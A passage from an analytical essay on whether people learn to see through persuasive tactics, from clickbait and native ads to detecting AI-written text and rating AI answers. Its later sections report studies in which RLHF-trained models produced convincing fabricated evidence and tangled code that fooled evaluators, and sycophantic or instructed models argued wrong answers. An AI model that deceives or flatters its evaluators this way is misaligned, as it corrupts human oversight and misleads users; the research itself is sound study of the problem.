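Whether people become discerning or merely distrustful probably depends on what they learn after they have judged a message. Economists divide goods by when a buyer can assess their quality. Buyers can assess a search good, such as a plain wooden table, before they pay, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only afterwards. They may never be able to assess a credence good, such as a car repair, because a driver seldom knows whether the part the mechanic replaced would have lasted.

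A clickbait headline advertises an experience good: the reader clicks and knows within a minute whether the story was worth it. People should therefore learn quickly which publishers disappoint them, and Facebook's users did eventually drift away from a feed with more clickbait. But Wasike's participants, who had presumably clicked on plenty of disappointing headlines, did barely better than chance at telling clickbait from ordinary headlines. A bad click wastes so little time that most people may never stop to work out what disappointing headlines have in common.

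A hotel notice is harder to check. A traveller who sees "only 2 rooms left" and books at once never learns whether the rooms would have sold out, while one who waits may find out by looking again the next day. So the people who fall for a false notice are the least likely to discover that it was false. For them the notice is close to a credence good, although investigators at Which? could expose some notices by clicking through to see what else was for sale.

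Expert advice is often a pure credence good. Patients with colds get better whether or not they take an unnecessary antibiotic, so they can't learn from their recovery which doctors to believe. They have to rely on a doctor's manner or reputation, which a persuader can imitate. An evaluator who never learns whether an AI's answer was correct faces much the same problem.

With experience goods, people mostly get feedback on the messages they accept. A reader who stops clicking on a publisher's headlines will not notice if its stories improve, and a shopper who distrusts all advertising never tries the honest advertiser's superior product. Too much distrust can therefore last indefinitely, whereas too much trust tends to correct itself because the trusting person keeps being disappointed.

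Feedback does not guarantee learning either. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had people practise telling true news from fake, some of them in a game, and told them after each item whether they had been right. They found no improvement in discernment in any version, with very strong statistical support for no effect. The preprint on 30 experiments also found no significant benefit from feedback.

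The likely explanation is that people can learn from feedback only if good and bad messages differ in some way they can see. Finding out that one headline about a vaccine was false does little to help a reader judge the next false headline, on a different subject, if its writer made it look like news. Feedback should work much better when bad messages share a visible feature.

### Spotting text written by AI

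AI-written text allows a test of this because it often has a recognizable style and researchers always know who or what wrote it. Most people start out unable to recognize AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, who were right 50–52% of the time about AI-written descriptions of people. In another study it cites, brief training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

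Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people tell AI writing from human writing. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue passages of Czech writing in many genres. They then showed each of 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of continuations, one by the AI and one from the original text, each about 100 words long, and asked which a person had written. A random half learned the right answer after every pair, and the others saw their results only at the end.

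The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the group without it. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair in the feedback group and did not rise in the other. Since every pair contained one text of each kind, participants could not score better by becoming more suspicious of everything, so the gain was in discernment.

Feedback also changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but without feedback, people did worse the surer they were, and when they felt most certain they were wrong more than half the time. Many had started out wrongly expecting AI writing to be stiff and hard to read. A few people without feedback stuck to such a rule throughout and were repeatedly wrong. Nobody in the feedback group did that, presumably because they soon saw the rule fail.

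Experience reading a type of text is not enough to make someone good at recognizing AI writing in it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who judged excerpts resembling German student theses. They recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Lecturers read a lot of student writing, but they rarely find out for certain whether a person or an AI wrote it.

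People who often write with AI are the best at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine freelancers to judge English articles of up to 1,000 words. The four who rarely or never wrote with language models labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, and were still quite confident in their judgments. The five who often wrote with the models correctly identified 93% of the AI articles in the first test and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones. Over five tests, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

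Signal detection puts these results on one scale. When people with a discernment of $d'$ choose between two texts, the share of their choices that are correct is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$, the inverse of $z$, converts a position on the bell curve back into a share.

| Readers | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Freelancers who did not write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 0.1 |
| Czech speakers without feedback (Milička and colleagues) | 0.2 |
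| German lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | 0.5 |
| Czech speakers with feedback (Milička and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Freelancers who often wrote with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 3.3 |

The texts and tasks differed, so only the large gap at the bottom of the table means much. Russell and colleagues gave their expert readers no feedback, but this doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary, because people can get it from their own work with models. Someone who asks a model for a draft and then edits it knows where the draft came from, and after a few months has read hundreds of samples whose source they knew.

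Other explanations are possible. Russell and colleagues first found one freelancer with a nearly perfect score and then looked for others with a similar background, so their five people may not represent frequent users in general. In the Czech study, people who used AI more often did no better, though using it to look things up is poor practice for judging prose. A long article also gives a reader much more evidence than 100 words do. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language-model specialists in nine languages, usually with a human text and an AI text side by side. The specialists averaged 87.6% correct, but only about 50% on Arabic tweets and on Vietnamese encyclopedia articles.

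The most pessimistic recent result is weaker than it looks. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people and concluded that readers cannot tell AI text from human text. But about 98% of the fragments were AI-written, which leaves perhaps 50 judgments of human writing for comparison. The paper also reports that the typical participant judged 12 fragments, which would make well over 2,318 judgments. The conclusion about ordinary readers still fits the other studies, since these readers were mostly untrained and received no feedback, but it does not show that people are unable to learn.

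What people learn can also go out of date. One of the five expert freelancers caught 26 of 30 articles by GPT-4o, but only 5 of 30 by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. When the researchers had o1-pro disguise its style, the same reader caught none. This reader had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author and, without feedback, had no way to notice that the rule had stopped working.

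Learning to spot AI writing, even perfectly, does not teach a reader to spot falsehood. The expert freelancers looked for overused words such as "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions, none of which makes an article untrue. Loth and colleagues asked about authorship and truth on separate scales because an AI's paraphrase of a true story is still true. AI authorship does not make a text bad, either. In one experiment that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, readers rated AI poems above human ones for rhythm and beauty. A reader who discounts every article that sounds like AI will reject accurate articles along with false ones, and will still believe false articles written by people.

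## How fast audiences learn and how fast tactics change

Premise 4 is that people learn at least as fast as the optimizer finds new tactics. Nobody appears to have measured both speeds for the same audience. A simple model can still show which quantities matter most, although its numbers are only illustrations.

### A model of the race

Suppose a hotel site introduces a tactic that raises bookings, and the gain shrinks as travellers get used to it, so that a share $e^{-t/\tau}$ of the original effect remains after $t$ days. A larger $\tau$ means travellers learn more slowly. With $\tau = 60$ days, 37% of the effect remains after two months. This curve has the same general shape as the learning curves Google measured among its users.

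The site drops the tactic after $T$ days and starts another that travellers have not met. Averaged over each tactic's life, the share of the effect that the site keeps is

$$\frac{\tau}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right).$$

A site that changes its tactic every 180 days keeps 32% of the effect, compared with 63% if it changes every 60 days and 89% if it changes every 14 days.

So far, nothing that travellers learn about one tactic helps them with the next. Now let $s$ be the carry-over, the share of their learning that does help. If a tactic has lost 40% of its effect when the site drops it, and $s$ is 0.5, the next tactic starts 20% below full strength. After many replacements, the starting strength settles at

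$$\frac{1 - s}{1 - s\,e^{-T/\tau}}.$$

Multiplying the two expressions gives the average share of the effect that the site keeps in the long run.

| New tactic every | No carry-over | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| 60 days | 63% | 39% | 9% |
| 14 days | 89% | 74% | 31% |
| 6 days | 95% | 87% | 51% |

A site that changes tactics quickly keeps most of their effect unless what the audience learns is very general. Even then, the site can recover some of the loss by changing tactics faster still, as long as carry-over is not complete ($s = 1$). Faster learning helps the audience much less than more general learning does. Without carry-over, if travellers learned twice as fast ($\tau = 30$ days), a site that changed tactics every fortnight would still keep 80% of the effect, down from 89%.

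Some real learning carries over well. People who had learned to ignore advertisements on the right of a page soon ignored them on the left too. But learning can also carry over because it is crude, as when one deceptive advertisement made Darke and Ritchie's participants warier of unrelated companies. Such general distrust would slow an optimizer down, but it doesn't help people tell good messages from bad. The learning that best supports premise 4 may therefore undermine premise 3, that bad messages lose more than good ones.

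The model also favours the audience in one respect, because every tactic's effect decays to nothing. If a tactic kept working on a few people, as slot machines do, the optimizer would do better than the table suggests.

### The supply of new tactics

A site that changes tactics every fortnight needs 26 a year. Booking.com tests far more changes than that, so the capacity to test them is unlikely to be the obstacle. Good ideas may be. Suppose that finding a new tactic costs as much as a full-strength tactic earns in $c$ days. Without carry-over, the most profitable replacement interval $T$ satisfies

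$$c = \tau\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{T}{\tau}\right)e^{-T/\tau}\right].$$

With $\tau = 60$, replacing a tactic every 14 days is best only if a new one costs about 1.4 days' earnings. If it costs 16 days' earnings, the site should wait 60 days, and if it costs 48, it should wait 180. Above 60 days' earnings, a replacement never recovers its cost, because a tactic's decaying gains add up to only 60 days' earnings over its lifetime.

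A language model can rephrase "only 2 rooms left" a hundred ways in a minute, but a traveller who doubts the count will probably doubt most of the rephrasings too. The new tactics that are easiest to produce are therefore likely to have the highest carry-over of doubt from old ones. A more distinct tactic, such as showing sold-out hotels beside the available ones, takes more imagination, and some ideas are illegal or too damaging to a company's reputation. However, companies can reuse old tactics once people have forgotten them.

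An optimizer can also use a tactic less often instead of replacing it, as Google did when it cut its own advertisements. In the auction model that PPC Land describes, an auction that ignores each user's history cannot come close to the best long-run revenue.

Newcomers help the optimizer too, since they have not learned anything yet. Suppose people leave the site at random after an average of $L$ days and newcomers take their places. Even if the site never changes its tactic, the audience as a whole always retains a share

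$$\frac{\tau}{\tau + L}$$

of the original response. If people stay for a year on average and $\tau$ is 60 days, that share is 14%. If they stay for only 60 days, it is half. Someone who visits once a year may remain close to a newcomer for a long time, as LinkedIn's infrequent members did. A site with a high turnover can therefore keep using a tactic that its regular visitors saw through long ago.

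### Advertisements that look like articles

Native advertising is paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it, so a habit of ignoring banners gives readers little protection against it. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) cites a content analysis in which 92% of the most-visited online news sites carried native advertising in 2015–2016.

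Amazeen and Wojdynski surveyed 800 American adults in early 2017. Most of them read an article called "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking", which was an advertisement for Bank of America. It appeared on a page that looked like Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal, with a label disclosing the sponsor. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the page had any advertising, where it was, and why they thought it was advertising. Only 9% identified the article as advertising.

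| Label on the article | Share who recognized it as advertising |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" or similar | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |

Some people may have recognized that the article was paid for but thought "advertising" meant only banners, so the true rates could be somewhat higher. Recognition was also low in an earlier study at Grady College in Georgia, in which 17 of 242 people identified a native advertisement, as Wang (2016) reported in *Some official evidence that many readers can't tell native ads from editorial*. Terms like "advertising" or "sponsored content" made people seven times more likely to identify it.

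These figures suggest that $\tau$ for a well-disguised tactic can be far longer than 60 days. People cannot get used to something they don't notice, and a reader who thinks an advertisement is journalism gets no correction. With a $\tau$ of two years, an optimizer that found one new tactic a year would keep 79% of its effect, even if no new people joined the audience.

Publishers can also keep $\tau$ long. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence from Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* that publishers made labels less prominent after advertisers complained that sponsored material was too recognizable. Publishers also had something to gain, since participants who recognized the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of seven, against 4.46 among those who did not. The researchers did not randomly assign recognition, so participants who recognized the advertisement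 may already have been more critical.

Younger and better-educated participants were more likely to recognize the advertisement. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that younger people have more practice because they get more of their news online. That would be the kind of learning premise 1 describes, but it still leaves an optimizer many readers who are less likely to recognize an advertisement.

More recent research on social media suggests that audiences have partly caught up. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tracked the eyes of 152 people as they scrolled through an imitation Instagram feed. Their gaze stopped an average of 5.0 times on a sponsored post and 6.5 times on an ordinary one. Total viewing time differed by only about a quarter of a second, on posts that people viewed for more than seven seconds.

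The researchers also checked whether looking early at a "sponsored" label or a "shop now" button made people leave a post sooner. Of more than 120 comparisons, 24 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about six. Most of the clearer effects were reductions in viewing time. This looks like weak learned avoidance, but ordinary posts may simply have been more interesting. Some participants did not notice the labels until late in their viewing.

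People may also overestimate how well they have adapted. In 2025, Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, commissioned research on TikTok and Instagram. Its *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing summary report* found that many people said they were confident they could spot influencers' advertisements, but their confidence did not consistently match their ability.

### When the audience expects exaggeration

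The decay model begins with people who know nothing about a tactic. Economists often begin instead with an audience that knows senders exaggerate and by how much. Since exaggeration no longer fools this audience, one might expect it to stop.

Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) explains why it may continue. In his model, employers judge a manager's ability from results, which also depend on luck and effort. They cannot see the effort, but they can work out how much to expect and subtract it before judging ability, so on average they judge correctly. The manager must still put in the expected effort, because employers would subtract it anyway and mistake the poorer results for a lack of ability. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics but finds that his conclusions remain qualitatively the same.

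Economists call this signal jamming. In Holmström's case the hidden action is useful work, but the same logic applies to exaggeration. Suppose every academic adviser overstates a student's merits by 10 points in a reference letter, and every reader subtracts 10. A student worth 80 gets a letter worth 90, and readers correctly conclude 80. This illustrates a point from Sobel's (2019) *Lying and Deception in Games*, "Lies need not be deceptive." If one adviser honestly writes 80, readers conclude 70, so no adviser can stop alone without hurting the student, although all of them could stop together without any loss.

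In a site's A/B test, an exaggerated message may do better than a plain one even when the audience's beliefs are accurate on average. Visitors expect exaggeration, so they discount the plain version too. The test correctly shows which message works better for that site, but it isn't evidence that exaggeration still deceives people.

Real audiences are more mixed. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a sender, such as a financial analyst, who addresses some people who see through exaggeration and others who take every claim literally. In their simplest example, the sender wants the audience's average estimate to be an amount $b$ above the true value $x$. If a share $\alpha$ of the audience is credulous, the sender claims

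$$x + \frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

The sophisticated listeners know this rule, work backwards and arrive at $x$. The credulous ones believe the claim. Averaging over both groups gives

$$\alpha\left(x + \frac{b}{\alpha}\right) + (1 - \alpha)x = x + b,$$

which is exactly what the sender wanted. For example, suppose an investment is worth 100 and the analyst wants the market's average estimate to be 110.

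| Credulous share of the audience | Analyst's claim | Error of each credulous investor | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 20 | 110 |
| 10% | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 1,000 | 110 |

As more investors learn, the analyst exaggerates more and loses nothing, while the investors who still believe the claims end up much worse off. This contradicts the hope that a wiser audience protects its least experienced members. Newcomers also matter more than in the decay model, because a steady trickle of them can sustain increasingly extravagant claims.

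The last row of the table is hard to believe, because someone who takes a claim of 120 at face value would probably doubt a claim of 1,100. The result also depends on claims having no upper limit, and a marketplace that rates products out of five stars has one. Kartik and colleagues note that when true values have a ceiling, messages may fully reveal only the values up to some threshold below that ceiling. Above the threshold, even a sophisticated listener can lose information.

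Penalties for lying can also limit exaggeration. In another of their examples, everyone in the audience is sophisticated, but the sender faces a penalty of $kv^2$ for exaggerating by $v$. The exaggeration then stays below $b/k$, so doubling $k$ halves the ceiling. The penalty may come from the law, the difficulty of faking evidence or the sender's own dislike of lying. An optimizer that simply keeps whatever raises the response has no such dislike, so restraint would have to come more from the law and the difficulty of faking evidence.

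### When some senders exaggerate better than others

To work out the truth from a claim, an audience must know how much the sender exaggerated. It can easily correct for the exaggeration if every sender adds 10 points, but it cannot do so exactly if some add 2, others add 20, and it cannot tell which is which. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. One of their examples is a search engine, which cannot reliably tell whether a high-ranking website is relevant or its owners are good at search engine optimization.

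Let a message's strength be the sum of the sender's quality and the sender's skill at gaming the judge, each measured from its average. Suppose both have variance 1 and are independent of each other. The judge estimates quality by multiplying the message by some weight $w$. The error is then $(1 - w)$ times quality minus $w$ times gaming, so the average squared error is

$$(1 - w)^2 + w^2.$$

The judge's remaining uncertainty is smallest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5. Even after making the best possible use of the message, the judge is left with half of the initial uncertainty of 1. Suppose a seller has a quality of 2 and no gaming skill. The judge estimates the seller's quality at 1, and gives the same estimate to a seller of average quality with a gaming skill of 2. The discount is correct on average, but it penalizes a good seller who lacks gaming skill and rewards an average seller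 who has it.

The damage depends on gaming skill being unrelated to quality. If better sellers always found it easier to send stronger messages, the strongest messages would still come from the best sellers, and a judge could infer quality from them.

So far, we have assumed that senders game by the same amount whatever the judge does. In Frankel and Kartik's model, senders game more when the judge gives messages more weight, so a message equals quality plus $w$ times gaming skill, where $w$ is that weight. A judge who begins by taking messages at face value ($w = 1$) finds that they contain a lot of gaming and cuts the weight to 0.5. Senders then game less, so messages become more reliable and the judge raises the weight to 0.8. Gaming increases again, and the judge lowers the weight to 0.61. The swings get smaller until the weight settles near 0.68, with 32% of the judge's uncertainty about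 quality remaining.

The judge can do slightly better by committing to a weight of 0.59. Senders then game less, and only 29% of the uncertainty remains. The judge has to keep to that weight even though the messages are now informative enough to justify 0.74, because raising it would lead senders to game more again.

A large platform such as Google may be able to keep such a commitment, since websites adjust to its ranking in particular, but a single traveller cannot, because hotels won't change their behaviour for her alone. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that the weight of 0.68 describes what happens in a competitive market, where anyone who ignores useful information does worse than those who use it.

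Audiences learn less when gaming is easier. If the same incentive produced three times as much gaming, the weight would settle at 0.40 and 60% of the uncertainty would remain. Commitment would reduce that only to 56%. In an earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), the same economists proved more generally that higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do. Showing the actions to more observers can have the same effect, so the original observers learn less.

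The audience in this model is never naive and adapts as well as possible, but it still ends up poorly informed because its attention to a feature gives senders a reason to fake that feature.

### Words that gave AI away

Something similar happened when readers began to treat certain words as signs of AI writing. In March and April 2024, researchers pointed out that "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and a few other words had become suspiciously common in scientific papers and peer reviews since the release of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked such words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. Use of the best-known ones, including "delve", began to fall in April 2024.

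If the fall was a response to the publicity, audiences learned much more slowly than authors changed tactics (premise 4). These words became notorious well over a year after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and authors began to drop them within weeks of that publicity.

Other researchers thought the likely cause was GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that. The new model could still have contributed later. The words were also easy to remove, since an author could delete them or tell a model to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta had the smaller GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts and told it to avoid four of the words, it used them much less, though they still appeared sometimes.

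The pattern continued the following year. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words associated with AI. Thirty became less common in 2025, but most of the others kept spreading.

| Share of articles containing the word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
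| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Scientists seem to have kept using AI as "delve" declined. In civil and environmental engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that the share of abstracts with AI-influenced vocabulary rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025. Newer habits are also appearing in other languages. A verb meaning "go beyond" appeared in 3.7% of Korean journal abstracts in 2024 and 12.2% in 2026, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). A reader who had learned to look for "delve" would miss more and more of this writing, just as one of the expert freelancers struggled to detect text from a newer model.

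Some words remained useful signs of AI writing. Geng and Trotta had identified "significant" as another word ChatGPT uses especially often, and its use kept rising after that of "delve" fell. They suggest that it is too common to make anyone suspicious, and that fewer people had read about it. This fits Frankel and Kartik's model, since authors have no reason to remove a word that readers do not hold against them. Geng and Trotta therefore recommend using common words to estimate how much AI has affected a large body of text. Such words are much less useful for judging a single abstract, which may well contain "significant" whoever wrote it.

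## Whether human evaluators of AI outputs would adapt

Research on advertising, clickbait and false news suggests that people learn to discount a tactic only if they encounter it repeatedly, can recognize it, find out afterwards whether the message was good, and have time and a reason to check. Repeated exposure is the only condition that paid raters and ordinary users of AI clearly meet, which weakens the hopeful argument that evaluators will learn to mark down flattering or misleading answers after reading enough of them.

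### What evaluators have to learn from

A regular chatbot user reads many answers from much the same system, and a paid rater reads answers for a living. Both have as much exposure to AI answers as any traveller has to a hotel site.

Some tactics are easier for evaluators to notice than others. Anyone can spot an answer that opens by praising the question. But an invented statistic looks like a real one, and only someone who follows an argument closely will see a flaw in it.

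Feedback on AI answers is even scarcer. People mostly ask AI systems about things they do not already know, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out, so they are badly placed to spot errors. The results of advice on careers, diet or money arrive late and depend on many other things. Historical and political questions may never be settled. An AI's answer to these questions is close to a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot assess even afterwards. Paid raters are often in a worse position than users, because they judge answers to other people's questions and never act on them.

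Users want good answers but have little reason to rate them carefully. Much public feedback comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on a rating. Paid raters have a reason to be accurate if their pay depends on accuracy, but they also have deadlines.

The effect of evaluators' suspicion also depends on how they give their judgments. In RLHF, a rater usually picks the better of two answers, often from the same model, and must still pick one even after becoming suspicious of everything the model writes. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this choice from the gap between the two answers' scores, so lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the prediction. General distrust therefore doesn't affect a reward model trained on such comparisons, which changes only if raters become more discerning about which answer is better.

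### Evaluators who have not yet adapted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) is an early demonstration of what RLHF can do to evaluators. People judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

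The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different models. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers scored each program on whether it passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this measure because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own.

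| | Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and 18.3 in programming. After the models were trained in the first reading setup, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

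The first two rows also show where the extra approval went. Approved outputs are either correct or wrong, and evaluators' errors are either wrong outputs they approved or correct ones they rejected. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

$$\text{rise in wrong approvals} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{rise in approval} + \text{rise in errors}),$$

with everything measured as a share of all outputs. For programming this gives about 14.4 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading setup, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points while approvals of correct answers fell by 4.8. Premise 3 holds that bad messages lose more than good ones as people adapt. Here people had not adapted, and the optimizer's gains went mainly to the bad outputs.

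Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, so training on the imperfect score was evidently the cause.

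Both the original and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's was convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of the economic statistics cited to support it. The trained model also selected real quotations that seemed to favour a wrong answer. The original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model did this less often, and its remaining fallacies were subtler.

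In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on running tests, and wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the training had never used those tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that people usually check for. Experienced programmers often look first for code that will crash on unusual input, such as code that reads past the end of a list. This learned defence works well against ordinary mistakes, but it was less effective against the trained model's programs because they were wrong in other ways.

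Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator a question only once, so nobody could get better at it by seeing it again. They also did not say which of the two models had written an output, so evaluators had no chance to learn that one was especially misleading. The researchers did not retrain the model on the evaluators' judgments. The experiment shows how people fare against new tactics before they adapt. Both models were small, and the evaluators had little time. Later experiments have let people deal with the same AI system repeatedly.

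### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and colleagues gave 123 students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that people usually answer no better than chance. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of a student's first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

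The table shows how often the adviser won students over when it disagreed with them.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Students became less susceptible to the unreliable advisers over the first four conversations. Their susceptibility rose again in the fifth, probably because that question was one the student had been unsure about. An adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on that question, compared with the roughly 40% who would have agreed with it if students had switched at random.

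People became less susceptible to an unhelpful adviser with exposure only when they were shown the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, overall, people who saw the answers followed a helpful adviser 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. People who did not see them followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

Even with feedback, students learned more about the adviser than about its arguments. In the fifth conversation, false answers persuaded them at least as often as true ones (82% against 76%). The group whose adviser had been right half the time may have done better at telling the two apart. False answers persuaded 71% of them and true answers about 87%, as implied by the published figures, but each percentage is based on little more than 20 people.

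Students were also unsure why a bad adviser gave bad advice. Those whose adviser was always wrong rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of seven. In the research on salespeople, suspicion depended on thinking about motives, but these students had noticed the errors and not settled on a motive. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

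In an earlier experiment, participants showed some learning that was closer to discernment. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A chat partner tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

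Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human partners, but lost about one point with each question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. For right answers, compliance fell by only 0.45 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed the same pattern in a follow-up. Compliance with human partners did not change.

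The quiz takers could partly supply their own feedback. When someone stayed confident of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. With human partners, the same experience made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues also had a language model count repetitive stylistic features in the conversations. It found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for people, so quiz takers may have begun to recognize Claude's way of arguing. These analyses were exploratory, and nobody asked the quiz takers what they had noticed.

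The results of the two experiments are consistent if people's own knowledge can substitute for feedback. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of Liu and colleagues' questions right, so they could sometimes recognize bad advice from their partner. Students scored 49% on Jones and colleagues' questions, and without the answers they had almost no way to check the adviser's advice. Evaluators are therefore most likely to adapt on subjects they know well, which are also the subjects where they need the least help.

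Much of this learning would also be of little use to a paid rater. Someone who knows that an adviser is unreliable can ignore the adviser, but that knowledge doesn't help a rater choose between two answers from the same model.

### Approval and accuracy

Flattery and agreement differ from false arguments because people may enjoy them even when they notice them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement but stayed respectful. A mildly sycophantic version led with support and criticized gently, and a strongly sycophantic version agreed even when the facts contradicted the user.

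In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers and argued for an alternative. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | not given | 4.41 | 4.26 |
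| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | not given | not given |

People rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than any other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. The version that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure got ratings that were no worse than the ordinary model's, but none that were significantly better. Optimizing for such ratings would therefore discourage the objective version, but making the ordinary model more flattering might not improve its ratings much.

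Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. The discussions were short, and the comparison does not show whether anyone's ratings changed with experience.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) followed 557 people over several rounds of a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, they said how confident they were, and a chatbot then gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule.

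Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, so it does not expose the mistake. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100 between the first and third rounds, but only 5.9% found the rule. When the chatbot showed random sequences of even numbers, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule.

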